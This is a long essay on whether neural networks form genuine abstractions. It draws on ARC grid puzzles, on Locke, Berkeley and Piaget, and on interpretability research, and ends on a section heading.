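# Do neural networks abstract? Visual, procedural and epistemic abstraction in learned systems

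## Abstraction and neural networks: the background

Abstraction means treating different things as the same in some respect and ignoring how they differ. People abstract when they call two very different animals dogs, or when they add apples the way they add coins. Artificial neural networks, the learned systems behind image recognition and chatbots, also turn many different inputs into similar internal states. Researchers disagree about whether those states count as abstractions, partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and partly because the word has several meanings.

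A small puzzle illustrates the question. The solver gets a few examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. In one example, the input has a two-cell blue bar, a four-cell red square and a seven-cell yellow zigzag on a black background, and the output is identical except that the zigzag is green. In the next, the input has a single yellow cell, a three-cell red corner and a six-cell orange rectangle, and only the rectangle turns green. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce its output. Most people will soon settle on the rule that the largest shape turns green.

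Puzzles of this type come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. A grid can measure from one cell to thirty by thirty, and each cell has one of ten colours (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

A solver needs several abilities to find the rule. Visual abstraction lets it see touching cells of the same colour as one shape, whatever the shape's position or outline. Procedural abstraction lets it apply an operation, "pick the item with the most of some property, then change it", which would work equally well on the tallest shape in a grid or the heaviest parcel on a shelf. Epistemic abstraction lets it hold the rule as a claim about this puzzle that an example could refute. "Turn yellow shapes green" fits the zigzag but fails on the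 next pair, where a yellow cell stays yellow. The first two abilities are not enough to make a solver reject that rule.

A system can have one of these abilities without another. A program that outlines shapes perfectly may have no way to compare them, and a sorting routine can find the largest number in any list but can't find a shape in a grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a puzzle generator that separates tasks in much the same way. It makes each task from a layout that sets out the objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the ones picked. In one task, the selector picks the objects inside a hollow rectangle and the action recolours them green. Replacing that selector with one that picks objects above a reference object, while keeping the same action, produces a different puzzle.

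### General ideas in Locke and Berkeley

"Abstraction" names both a process and its product. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a multidisciplinary glossary, defines the process as forming general ideas by extracting similarities from experience, language or other concepts. *Beyond concreteness* notes that all 54 of the glossary's co-authors endorsed that wording, but calls the definition of abstraction unsettled, since "abstract" can be the opposite of "specific" (animal as against fish) or of "concrete" (beauty as against necklace). The grid puzzle concerns the contrast with "specific". *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* lists six senses of abstraction distinguished by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, including generalising across the members of a category and the summary representation that makes such generalising possible. That summary representation is the product,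 and people look for it when they examine a network's internals.

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, gave the classic account of general ideas, in which the mind makes them by subtraction. A child's first ideas are of individuals, such as the nurse and the mother. Later the child notices that many other creatures resemble them, and forms an idea that applies to them all, the idea of man. Locke argued that the child does this only by leaving out what is peculiar to Peter and James, Mary and Jane, and keeping what they have in common, without making anything new. Leaving out the human shape as well, and keeping only a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion, produces the idea of animal.

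The general idea of a triangle is hard to explain by subtraction. Every triangle has particular angles, so an idea that leaves them out seems to be an idea of something that could not exist. Locke acknowledged this difficulty, writing that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once".

George Berkeley challenged that sentence in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*. He wrote that he could imagine a hand or an eye apart from the rest of the body, but that any hand he imagined had some particular shape and colour. He invited readers to check whether they could find in their own thoughts a triangle of no particular kind.

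Berkeley held that general thinking is still possible, because a particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of its sort. For example, a geometer who shows how to bisect a line draws one black line an inch long, and the result holds for every line because this one serves as a sign for the rest. Berkeley also asked how we can know that a proof about one right-angled isosceles triangle holds for other triangles. He answered that the diagram includes the right angle but the proof never mentions it, so the proof would still work if the angle were different.

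Some scholars deny that Locke was talking about pictures at all, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley*, scholars still dispute exactly what Berkeley's argument against abstraction is. Berkeley's objection seems strongest against pictures. A description such as "three straight sides" easily omits the angles, and Berkeley himself observed that the definition of a triangle does not specify its size, colour or angles.

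Both proposals can be applied to machines. If Locke was right, an abstract internal state should leave out details, so a state for "largest shape" should be the same whether the shape is blue or red. On Berkeley's account, the state can keep the colour as long as later steps don't use it. An investigator who searches only for states that omit details could therefore overlook a system that is general in Berkeley's sense.

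In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) observes that Locke and Hume often asserted that the mind extracts abstract knowledge from experience, but could not explain how because people then knew so little about the brain. He thinks neural networks might supply some of the missing explanations, since they are physical systems that start with few or no built-in concepts and whose workings researchers can examine.

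### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic element, the unit, takes several numbers in and gives one number out:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs. The w's are the weights, which set how much each input counts, and b is a constant offset. The function f is a simple nonlinear function; a common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

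A neural network's arithmetic automatically loses some detail. A unit that adds its inputs gives the same output for 3 and 4 as for 5 and 2, and the ReLU function turns every negative total into zero. It is therefore unsurprising, by itself, that a network maps different inputs to the same state.

The weights come from training. Engineers start with random values, run the network on examples, and compute a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction,

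new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the size of the step, and repeats this many times over. For a language model the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict what comes next. The loss registers only wrong outputs, so any internal arrangement that lowers it will do, whether or not a person would recognise it as a concept.

Convolutional networks, which engineers built mainly for images, apply the same small patch of weights at every position in the picture, so a patch that responds to a vertical edge responds to it wherever it appears. Many of these networks also pool their responses, for instance by keeping only the strongest one in each neighbourhood, which discards its exact position. Part of their insensitivity to position is therefore designed rather than learned.

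Transformers, the design behind today's language models, cut the input into pieces called tokens and keep a running list of numbers for each one. Information moves between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head scores how relevant the other tokens are (in most language models, only the earlier ones), converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds in information from those tokens in those proportions. One well-studied type, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next. Buckner quotes an analysis by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found heads that do something similar when the earlier pair only resembles the current one. They suggested that literal copying might be a special case of a more general algorithm. If so, repeating a string may be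 more closely related to something like translating it than it appears.

A language model usually receives the grid puzzle as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. The input doesn't mark out shapes, so the model has to work out which cells belong together. In a grid thirty cells wide, for example, two cells that touch vertically are thirty digits apart. Networks also abstract on two timescales. Training on an enormous number of examples can make a network lastingly sensitive to connected shapes, but it has to infer the rule about the largest shape within a single run, from two or three pairs of grids.

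### Why correct answers are not enough

In the two example pairs above, the shapes that turned green were a yellow zigzag and an orange rectangle. In the usual ARC coding, blue is 1, red is 2, yellow is 4 and orange is 7. The largest shape in each grid therefore also has the highest colour number, so "recolour the shape with the highest number" fits both examples without referring to size. That rule is a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives the right answers on the examples without the intended concept. A system that uses the shortcut gets full marks as long as the test grids share the coincidence. A grid with a nine-cell blue square (1) and a two-cell grey bar (5) would expose it, because the shortcut would turn the bar green instead of the square.

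Models do take shortcuts like this one. Beger and colleagues gave reasoning models 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that are simple for people and grouped by concept. They asked each model for its rule as well as its output grid, then classified the rules by hand. One task called for removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but it relies on arbitrary colour numbers and gave the wrong output on the test grid. In other cases, an unintended rule produced the right grid. OpenAI's o3, using text input and programming tools, got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for human participants. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent for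 the humans.

The comparison with people is rougher than those figures suggest. The human participants saw coloured images rather than digits, and the team could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind their correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from what produced its grid, though the two agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well state better rules. Even with these caveats, a correct grid does not show that a system has grasped the concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced these puzzles, had already criticised that inference, noting that researchers rarely check more closely whether systems that succeed on such problems have the concept.

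A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have missed the abstraction or failed to apply it. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the grids as images, it stated the intended rule on 40.0 per cent of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2 per cent. On at least some tasks, o3 seems to have found the rule but applied it incorrectly.

Testing each puzzle on more grids helps, because a wrong rule is less likely to get ten grids right by coincidence than one. Mondorf and colleagues used ten grids for each of 1,600 new tasks and tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best model solved 63 per cent of grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks. A score of seven out of ten does not show whether a model applied the right rule carelessly or used a similar rule that gives the right answer seven times in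 ten.

### Looking inside

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, offers another sort of evidence. Much of it looks for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring finding that high-level concepts often behave roughly like directions in the space of activations, the list of numbers that describes the network's state. For example, moving the activations in one direction makes the state more "large", and moving them in the opposite direction makes it less so.

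A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. In the grid puzzle, a probe might predict the location of the largest shape from the activation for each input. If it succeeds on grids outside its training set, the activation contains that information, although the network may not use it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. Researchers train this second network to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which the network learns during training. They then inspect which inputs activate a given feature and try to work out what it represents.

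An intervention changes an activation while the network is running, to see how the output changes. Suppose a network is recolouring the largest shape in each grid, and that shape is at the top left of one grid and the bottom right of another. A researcher can copy the part of the activation that seems to encode "largest shape" from the run on the first grid into the run on the second. If the network now recolours the top-left shape in the second grid, the copied numbers helped determine which shape it recoloured. A probe alone could not have established this. A formal theory describes when such swaps support a claim about the algorithm a network follows.

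*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which researchers can record an organism's neural activity in unlimited detail and alter it with unlimited precision. It notes that many authors over the decades have argued that these researchers would still be far from a good explanation of cognition. Researchers can already come close to this position with an artificial network, since they can read and change every weight and activation. They still have to decide which of those numbers to treat as a representation, and what it would mean for that representation to be abstract.

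## Three kinds of abstraction and how they relate to published distinctions

Solving the grid puzzle takes three abilities, and each needs a firmer definition. Visual abstraction means representing what different appearances share, whatever their position, lighting, size or style. Procedural abstraction means representing an operation or rule separately from the particular items it applies to. Epistemic abstraction means representing what is the case in a general form, one that supports inference and that the system revises on evidence. In the puzzle where the largest shape turns green, they come to this:

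| Kind | Left out | Kept | What the solver can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Where the shape sits and how its outline runs | Which cells belong together as one shape | Pick out shapes in a grid it has never met |
| Procedural | Which shapes happen to be in the grid | The steps and their order: compare sizes, pick the biggest, recolour it | Run the same steps on other shapes |
| Epistemic | Which example pairs suggested the rule | A claim about the puzzle that could be false | Predict the next output, and drop the claim if a pair contradicts it |

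These three labels are a working division. No established taxonomy seems to use them together, and psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have classified abstraction in other ways.

A detail "left out" at one step can be essential to the next. The definition of visual abstraction includes "whatever their size", yet this puzzle depends on size. The solver has to treat a two-cell bar and a seven-cell zigzag equally as shapes while keeping track of their sizes for the comparison. It also needs the position of the largest shape to paint the output, although the rule never mentions position.

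Procedural abstraction comes in degrees. A system might recolour the largest shape in any grid and still fail when the rule concerns the tallest one. It has separated the operation from the particular shapes but not from the property of size. A more general procedure takes both the property and the change made to the shape as variables.

Unlike the other two kinds, epistemic abstraction can be wrong about something. A routine that recolours the largest shape is useless in a puzzle about the smallest, but it isn't false. A solver that held the false claim "yellow shapes turn green" after the first pair and gave it up after the second would still show epistemic abstraction. The definition doesn't require consciousness, or knowledge in the philosopher's sense of justified true belief.

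### Prototypes and programs

The psychologist Stephen Reed, in *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction*, distinguishes three senses of "abstract". An entity such as justice is abstract because it has no material referent. A person abstracts by attending to only some attributes of a complicated stimulus. An idea is abstract if it applies to many instances of a category. The second and third senses fit every row of the table above, because each kind of abstraction ignores some attributes and covers many cases. Reed's scheme explains what makes a representation abstract but doesn't specify what it is an abstraction of.

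For categories, Reed counts remembered examples as concrete representations and groups rules, prototypes and schemas together as abstract ones. This grouping is awkward for studying networks, though it may suit a theory of categories, because a network could represent something like an average cat without having any rules. Similarly, none of Barsalou's six senses of abstraction, which he lists again in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, is specifically about operations.

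Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, separates prototypes from rules. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* starts from the idea that people abstract by comparing things, which they can do in two ways. One way, which he calls value-centric abstraction, compares things by distance, so similarity is a matter of degree. For example, someone who finds beetles of several species in a garden can group them by overall similarity and merge each group into a prototype, which has what the group shares but looks like no single beetle. A new beetle then belongs with the nearest prototype.

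Program-centric abstraction relies on exact structure. A programmer who has written two functions may notice that parts of them have the same steps, and write a single function that does both jobs. If each function is represented as a graph of operations, the programmer is looking for a subgraph that occurs identically in both, regardless of how similar the functions look.

The two kinds need different amounts of data. Chollet thinks prototypes need a lot of experience, whereas a structural match can work from as few as two instances, which is about what a grid puzzle supplies. In his example, a network trained to sort five numbers needs masses of data, still makes occasional errors, and needs complete retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of Python will sort a list of any length. Networks do better at recognising handwritten digits, where a programmer might write thousands of lines of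 rules and reach only 90 per cent accuracy.

Visual abstraction resembles Chollet's value-centric kind and procedural abstraction his program-centric kind, but only loosely, because he divides abstractions by how the comparison works and this report divides them by what they are about. For example, which cells touch is a visual question with an exact answer. One black row through the middle of a shape makes it two shapes, however similar the pictures look. Epistemic abstraction has no counterpart in his scheme, because someone could arrive at a claim about beetles by either route. Chollet describes his two kinds as poles of a spectrum and doubts that many tasks involve only one.

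Chollet also makes the much stronger claim that deep learning has "basically no ability" to generate program-centric abstraction. The distinction doesn't depend on that claim, which looks out of date. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on logic problems that have no subject matter to recognise, and a program checks every step of the proofs. Frontier models did well on several of the basic tasks but were far from solving the hardest.

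### Abstraction as a change of representation

Older work in AI used a broader definition. In *A theory of abstraction*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992) informally describe abstraction as mapping a representation of a problem onto a new representation. For instance, a thirty-by-thirty grid could become a list of three shapes, each with a size and a colour.

Almost any re-encoding would fit that description. Jean-Daniel Zucker, in *A grounded theory of abstraction in artificial intelligence* (2003), narrowed it by requiring that abstraction reduce the quantity of information, whereas reformulation only rearranges it. Reading a grid by columns instead of rows is a reformulation because anyone could recover the original, while the list of sizes and colours is an abstraction because many different grids would produce the same list.

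Zucker's account doesn't separate the three kinds, but it does provide a check for all of them, which is whether any detail has been removed. This check is harder to apply to language models than it sounds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that each block of a transformer adds its results to a token's running list of numbers and passes the old contents along. A detail can therefore remain recoverable long after later layers have stopped using it, like the right angle in Berkeley's diagram.

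### What people observe and what they do

Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, divided abstraction by its source. Empirical abstraction draws on what a person observes, while reflective abstraction draws on the person's own "coordinations", the ways they order, match and combine things.

Von Glasersfeld (1991) gives an example of empirical abstraction in *Abstraction, Re-Presentation, and Reflection*. A child who has met only red apples takes redness to be part of being an apple. After seeing yellow apples, the child replaces "red" in the concept with a variable for colour. Von Glasersfeld uses this to answer Berkeley, who was right that any apple we picture has some particular colour. Recognising an apple, however, requires only a concept with such a variable, and we don't need to be able to picture the variable.

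To study reflective abstraction, Piaget had children aged four to twelve order objects by size and compare the resulting series. Suppose a child lines up sticks by length and then dolls by height. The child may notice that the two tasks were the same, a similarity that lies in the child's actions rather than in any stick or doll.

Piaget also described an in-between case, pseudo-empirical abstraction, in which a child reads a sum off an abacus as if it were a property of the beads, although it came from the child's own counting. "Largest" in the grid puzzle is rather like this. A shape is largest only relative to the others, so the solver has to compare them to find it, but can then treat being largest as a visible property like colour.

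Empirical abstraction is close to the visual kind and reflective abstraction to the procedural kind, with two mismatches. Piaget included the feel of one's own movements among the sources of empirical abstraction, so learning a tennis serve counts as empirical even though a serve is a procedure. And a network that learned an operation from examples would have procedural abstraction even without drawing on its own operations, which reflective abstraction requires.

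Piaget's remaining category, reflected abstraction, is reflective abstraction that has become conscious. He and his colleague Rolando Garcia thought that people often use a structure of thought without grasping it. Their example was Aristotle, who used the logic of relations but left it out of the logic he constructed. Reflected abstraction is the closest of Piaget's categories to epistemic abstraction about a procedure, but it differs in requiring awareness, which no current experiment could establish in a network.

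### Three tiers of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz's framework for language models is the closest published distinction to the working division. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and tie each of three tiers of understanding to a level of organisation inside the network.

Conceptual understanding depends on features, meaning directions in activation space. A feature connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

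State-of-the-world understanding depends on links between features. Most of these links are in the weights of the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token separately. In an idealised case, one large weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature would store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. This tier also includes situations that change, such as a board position that a network tracks from a list of moves.

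Principled understanding depends on circuits, which are groups of attention heads and other components that together carry out a reusable computation. The main example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round as they do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13. The network first memorised its training sums. It became accurate on sums it had not seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, and by then it had replaced the memorised answers with one rule, which converts the numbers to angles and adds the angles.

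Conceptual understanding is broader than visual abstraction. A feature that links photographs of a bridge to its names in several languages covers descriptions as well as appearances, and the descriptive part doesn't fit neatly under any of the three working labels. The tier of facts corresponds roughly to epistemic abstraction, but Beckmann and Queloz, like many philosophers, tie understanding to connections that really hold. On their account, a solver that believed the false rule about yellow shapes would not understand the puzzle. It would still have a general claim that it could use and correct.

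The two schemes differ at the top tier. Beckmann and Queloz call the induction head "content-agnostic", since it continues a repeated name and a repeated string of random tokens in the same way, but they deny that it embodies a principle, because it connects no facts. By the definitions used here, the induction head and the addition circuit are both good examples of procedural abstraction. It is doubtful whether the addition circuit is also epistemic, because correct sums alone do not show that the network could use the principle to answer other questions about numbers, and the circuit stops changing when training ends. Beckmann and Queloz would call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to fluid understanding, in which a system finds a new principle when given a new problem.

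### Where the kinds overlap

Some relations, such as "same as", belong to all three kinds. A solver can see that the green zigzag in the output has the same outline as the yellow one in the input. It can compute sameness, for instance by counting the cells of two shapes and checking whether the totals are equal. It can also believe that the green zigzag is the yellow one with its colour changed, rather than a new object that replaced it. The pictures are identical either way, but the two beliefs could lead to different guesses about a puzzle in which objects also move.

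Sameness can also apply to judgements of sameness. In the hierarchical equality task, a subject sees two pairs of items and judges whether the relation within one pair matches the relation within the other. Two circles and two squares match, because the members of each pair are the same. A circle with a star and a square with a triangle also match, because the members of each pair differ. The obvious method is to test each pair for sameness and then test whether the two results are the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that an algorithm of this sort is a causal abstraction of a trained network that generalises on the task, meaning that the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. The match appears only after the activations are translated, because the network spreads each intermediate result over many units. This resembles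 the pattern Piaget described, in which the output of one operation becomes material for another. It also suggests that we may be able to classify a particular use of a relation as a visual or procedural abstraction, but not the relation as a whole.

A system can also know about a procedure. Most adults can add a column of numbers, which is procedural, and many also have the epistemic knowledge that the order of the numbers does not affect the total. A language model's judgments can also differ from what it does. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that the same models rejected when they saw them in isolation. Perhaps the models had the right general claim about what follows from what but failed to apply it while writing. A single inference may also be easier to get right than a step in a long proof.

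### A ladder, or three separate abilities?

Beckmann and Queloz call their tiers hierarchical, and according to von Glasersfeld, Piaget found that conscious understanding of an action nearly always lags well behind the ability to perform it. Both suggest that the three kinds of abstraction might form a hierarchy too. If visual abstraction were the lowest level, procedural the middle and epistemic the highest, they should appear in that order during training, damage to a lower level should ruin the ones above it, and no system should have a higher level without the lower ones.

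That last prediction is false in general. One counterexample is the sorting routine that can't find a shape in a grid. Another is someone who has never ridden a bicycle but knows that riders stay upright by steering into a fall. This person has a general claim about a procedure but has not learned the procedure. Beckmann and Queloz's order is also different, since they put facts below rules.

If the kinds are independent, researchers should be able to disable one without harming the others, and to repair a failure by fixing only the missing kind. In an experiment by Yun, Sun and Pavlick, reported in *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, language models did poorly on a range of abstract reasoning tasks when they had no examples to learn from, but adjusting a small set of parameters that encode the input brought performance close to perfect. It looks as though the rest of the model could already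 do most of the reasoning once the input was in a usable form, as independence predicts. But the improvement did not always transfer to other datasets. The new encoding may have suited the quirks of one dataset, or even taken over part of the reasoning.

The three kinds of abstraction can be independent in general and still depend on one another within a task. The grid puzzle is presented as cells, so a solver has to find the shapes before it can compare their sizes, and it will struggle to test a rule about sizes if it can't compare them. Describing the shapes in words and giving their sizes removes the visual step but leaves the rest of the puzzle unchanged. The order of dependence therefore seems to belong to particular tasks, and an experimenter can remove a step by changing how the problem is presented.

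Language models complicate these predictions because they tend to run several mechanisms at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that followed an argument's logical form. Other mechanisms, which responded to the plausibility of the statements, could override that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits, so its answers sometimes failed to show that it had the procedure. Answers can also stay correct after an experimenter disables a circuit, because a memorised fact or a cruder rule may have supplied them.

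## What would make a learned abstraction genuine

A thermostat set to 18 degrees turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than that, whether a window is open or the night is freezing. In a minimal sense it abstracts, as does any function that gives the same output for several inputs, because the output doesn't show which input produced it.

Some writers need only this minimal sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes AI models, markets and bureaucracies as systems that reduce complex realities to more tractable "coarse-grainings" or abstractions. That usage helps with comparing institutions, but it trivializes the question of whether neural networks abstract, because even a thermostat abstracts in this sense. We can find stricter conditions by looking at devices that discard differences but have nothing we would want to call a concept.

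### Four conditions

A hash function can sort many files into the same numbered bin even if they have nothing else in common. A genuine abstraction must be more selective, removing irrelevant differences while preserving relevant ones. In the grid puzzle, a state for "largest shape" should not depend on colour, but it should change when a different shape becomes the largest.

Locke's account of general ideas requires this, and so does *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022). The paper's example is Josie, a five-year-old who goes to nursery by car with her mother and walks to the shops with her father. From such outings she forms the concept of a journey, with a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination. The concept does not depend on the colour of the car. When a computer game requires her to fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she knows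 to look for a means of transport.

Berkeley would reject the condition if it required the state itself to lack the irrelevant detail. His objection does not apply to a weaker version, which requires only that later steps respond in the same way whatever that detail is.

Collapse is not enough, as a lookup table shows. A table that listed every training grid with the location of its largest shape would ignore colour perfectly but have no entry for a new grid. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a table to hold intelligent conversations, finding the user's words in a giant database and returning the matching reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model might still succeed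 only on inputs close to its training examples.

The second condition is therefore that the abstraction apply to new cases. Shanahan and Mitchell require that a concept apply to a wider domain than the one in which the agent acquired it. New samples from the same source as the training data test this only weakly, and a better test uses cases that differ from the training data in a chosen way. For example, Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the subject was next to its verb, which still made the two agree when many words separated them.

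Not everyone would insist on reach. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so if the state and certain background conditions together guarantee it. A state that tracked triangles only in brightly lit pictures could meet that definition if the lighting counted as a background condition. There is also no natural threshold for how much reach to require, because every human concept fails somewhere too.

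The third condition is that the system uses the internal state, meaning that its later computation depends on it. A state can carry accurate information that the system never uses. Millière and Buckner make use one of two main conditions on representation, along with the condition that the state carries reliable information. Their example is grammatical number. In one study, erasing information about number from a language model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects, so the model had been using that information. Interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two runs, can test for use more precisely.

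Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would probably object to this condition. They consider methods for examining a model's internals too fragile to establish whether it has anything like beliefs or intentions, and want to base such claims on behaviour. Their caution about the methods is reasonable, but behavioural tests can miss differences too. A solver that recolours the largest shape and one that recolours the shape with the highest colour number can't be told apart by their outputs until someone thinks of a grid where the largest shape doesn't have the highest colour number.

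On a generous reading, the thermostat meets all three conditions. It responds to cold whatever the cause, it works in rooms its makers never saw, and its switch controls the boiler. But it can't combine its "cold" state with anything else, to register that the kitchen is colder than the hall, for example, or that yesterday was cold as well. The fourth condition, recombination, requires the same unit to do the same job in new contexts.

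Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case for recombination in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", and the obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks either can't account for this ability or account for it only by implementing a conventional symbol system.

Millière and Buckner report mixed results from experiments on artificial languages. Standard transformers put known words into familiar grammatical structures almost perfectly, but in early tests they failed almost completely when the structure was new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than any in training. Later researchers traced part of the failure to quirks in the test's notation for meanings, and removing those quirks improved the transformers' performance significantly.

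Recombination is the easiest condition to reject. Buckner defends a minimal notion of inference that includes animals without language, which may reason by comparing rich mental maps rather than rearranging sentence-like parts. People also recombine imperfectly. One network trained on many small artificial languages matched human accuracy on new instructions and reproduced typical human mistakes, but critics found that it failed on trivial variations. Whether those failures count against the network depends on whether it should be judged against an ideal symbol system or a person.

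### The possibility of being wrong

Even if a state meets all four conditions, it can be unclear what it is an abstraction of. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a frog whose brain enters a certain state in response to flies, and occasionally to a bee. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. But Millière and Buckner think the capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere effect or reflex.

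Neural networks raise the same problem. Suppose a network's internal state usually responds to the largest shape in a grid but occasionally responds to the brightest one. The state could represent "largest" and sometimes be wrong, in which case the network has the intended abstraction but applies it unreliably. It may instead represent "largest or brightest" and always be right, in which case the network has a different abstraction.

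Many philosophers settle such cases by asking what the state is for. Frogs have their fly-detecting state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so a response to a bee is an error. Training can play the role of evolution in a network, because it preserves states that carry useful information for the task. This approach works less well when the training data contain a shortcut. If the largest shape in every training grid also has the highest colour number, tracking either property lowers the loss equally. The training history then gives no reason to say the state is for size rather than colour number.

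Once a theory specifies what counts as correct, researchers can test whether a particular failure is a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for a model that produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the activation as plural, the researcher shifts the activation towards singular without changing the other information in it. If the verb then becomes singular, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe had instead classified the original activation as singular, the fault would more likely lie in how the model chose the verb.

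Error matters most for epistemic abstraction, which involves claims that can be false. Grammatical number is a fact about language, and tracking it clearly helps a network predict the next word. It is less clear that training on next-word prediction could give a state the function of representing something outside language. One answer, from Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, is that later training on human preferences selects states partly because they contribute to factually accurate answers. On that view, representing the world depends on the history of learning, so a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

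Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They collect five conditions from theories of representation: a state should carry information, have causal effects, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five and have internal states that are true or false, though they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Their evidence comes from studies of several kinds of state, including a study of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, so it doesn't follow that any single state in a chatbot meets all five conditions. Only the structural condition is close to recombination, and a state can mirror the structure of what it represents without having parts that can be reused elsewhere.

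### Does similarity presuppose what it should explain?

The philosopher Jesse Lopes has revived an old argument that learning from similarity can't produce concepts. Suppose a learner sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle. According to the empiricist account, the learner notices what the triangles share and ignores their colours. But the red triangle also resembles the red square. Edmund Husserl, who developed the argument against the empiricists, observed that every object belongs to many "circles of similars", and asked what distinguishes one circle from another. If the answer is "similarity in shape", the learner must already grasp shape, so the account is circular. If the answer is that the triangles' similarity resembles other similarities, the same question arises about that resemblance, and so on without end.

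Lopes applies this to convolutional image networks, whose pooling steps summarise similar responses. In his view, these networks can only group things that are roughly alike, whereas a concept has to be exactly the same each time it is used in reasoning. He takes from W. V. Quine the idea that objects in the full sense require an "apparatus of identity and quantification", the devices that let us count things and say that this one is the same as that one. He proposes a hybrid in which a network's learning triggers symbols in a separate language of thought.

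A very small network shows where the argument goes wrong. Take a single unit with four inputs, for red, green, square and triangle, each of which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. Training it to output 1 for the two triangles and 0 for the square requires weights such that

w(red) + w(triangle) = 1

w(green) + w(triangle) = 1

w(red) + w(square) = 0

The first two lines can both hold only if red and green have the same weight. A green square, which was not in the training data, must therefore get the same output as the red square, 0, which is correct. If the targets are instead 1 for the red shapes and 0 for the green one, the same reasoning makes the weights for square and triangle equal, and the unit sorts by colour. The objects and their similarities are the same in both cases, so the training targets determine whether the unit compares them by shape or by colour. The unit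 needs no prior concept of either.

The unit also groups inputs by equal output, which is stricter than grouping them by similarity. If A and B produce the same number, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. Similarity doesn't guarantee this, since A can resemble B and B can resemble C while A hardly resembles C. Large networks seldom produce exactly equal activations, but a threshold or a final choice of label can still give different inputs the same output.

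Lopes could fairly reply that the four inputs already separate colour from shape, whereas a real image network has to build its own detectors from pixels. But it learns them from the same error signal, so the regress still doesn't begin. His point about counting and identity is harder to dismiss, because sorting triangles from squares is not yet the ability to think "the same triangle as before". But that point concerns recombination rather than abstraction in general, and he made it about image networks, not transformers. Millière and Buckner discuss a transformer, trained on simple symbolic programs, that learned to follow chains of variable assignments whatever the variables and values were. They leave open whether such a mechanism amounts to a language of thought, but engineers didn't have to add it as a separate system.

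### Things or statistical artefacts?

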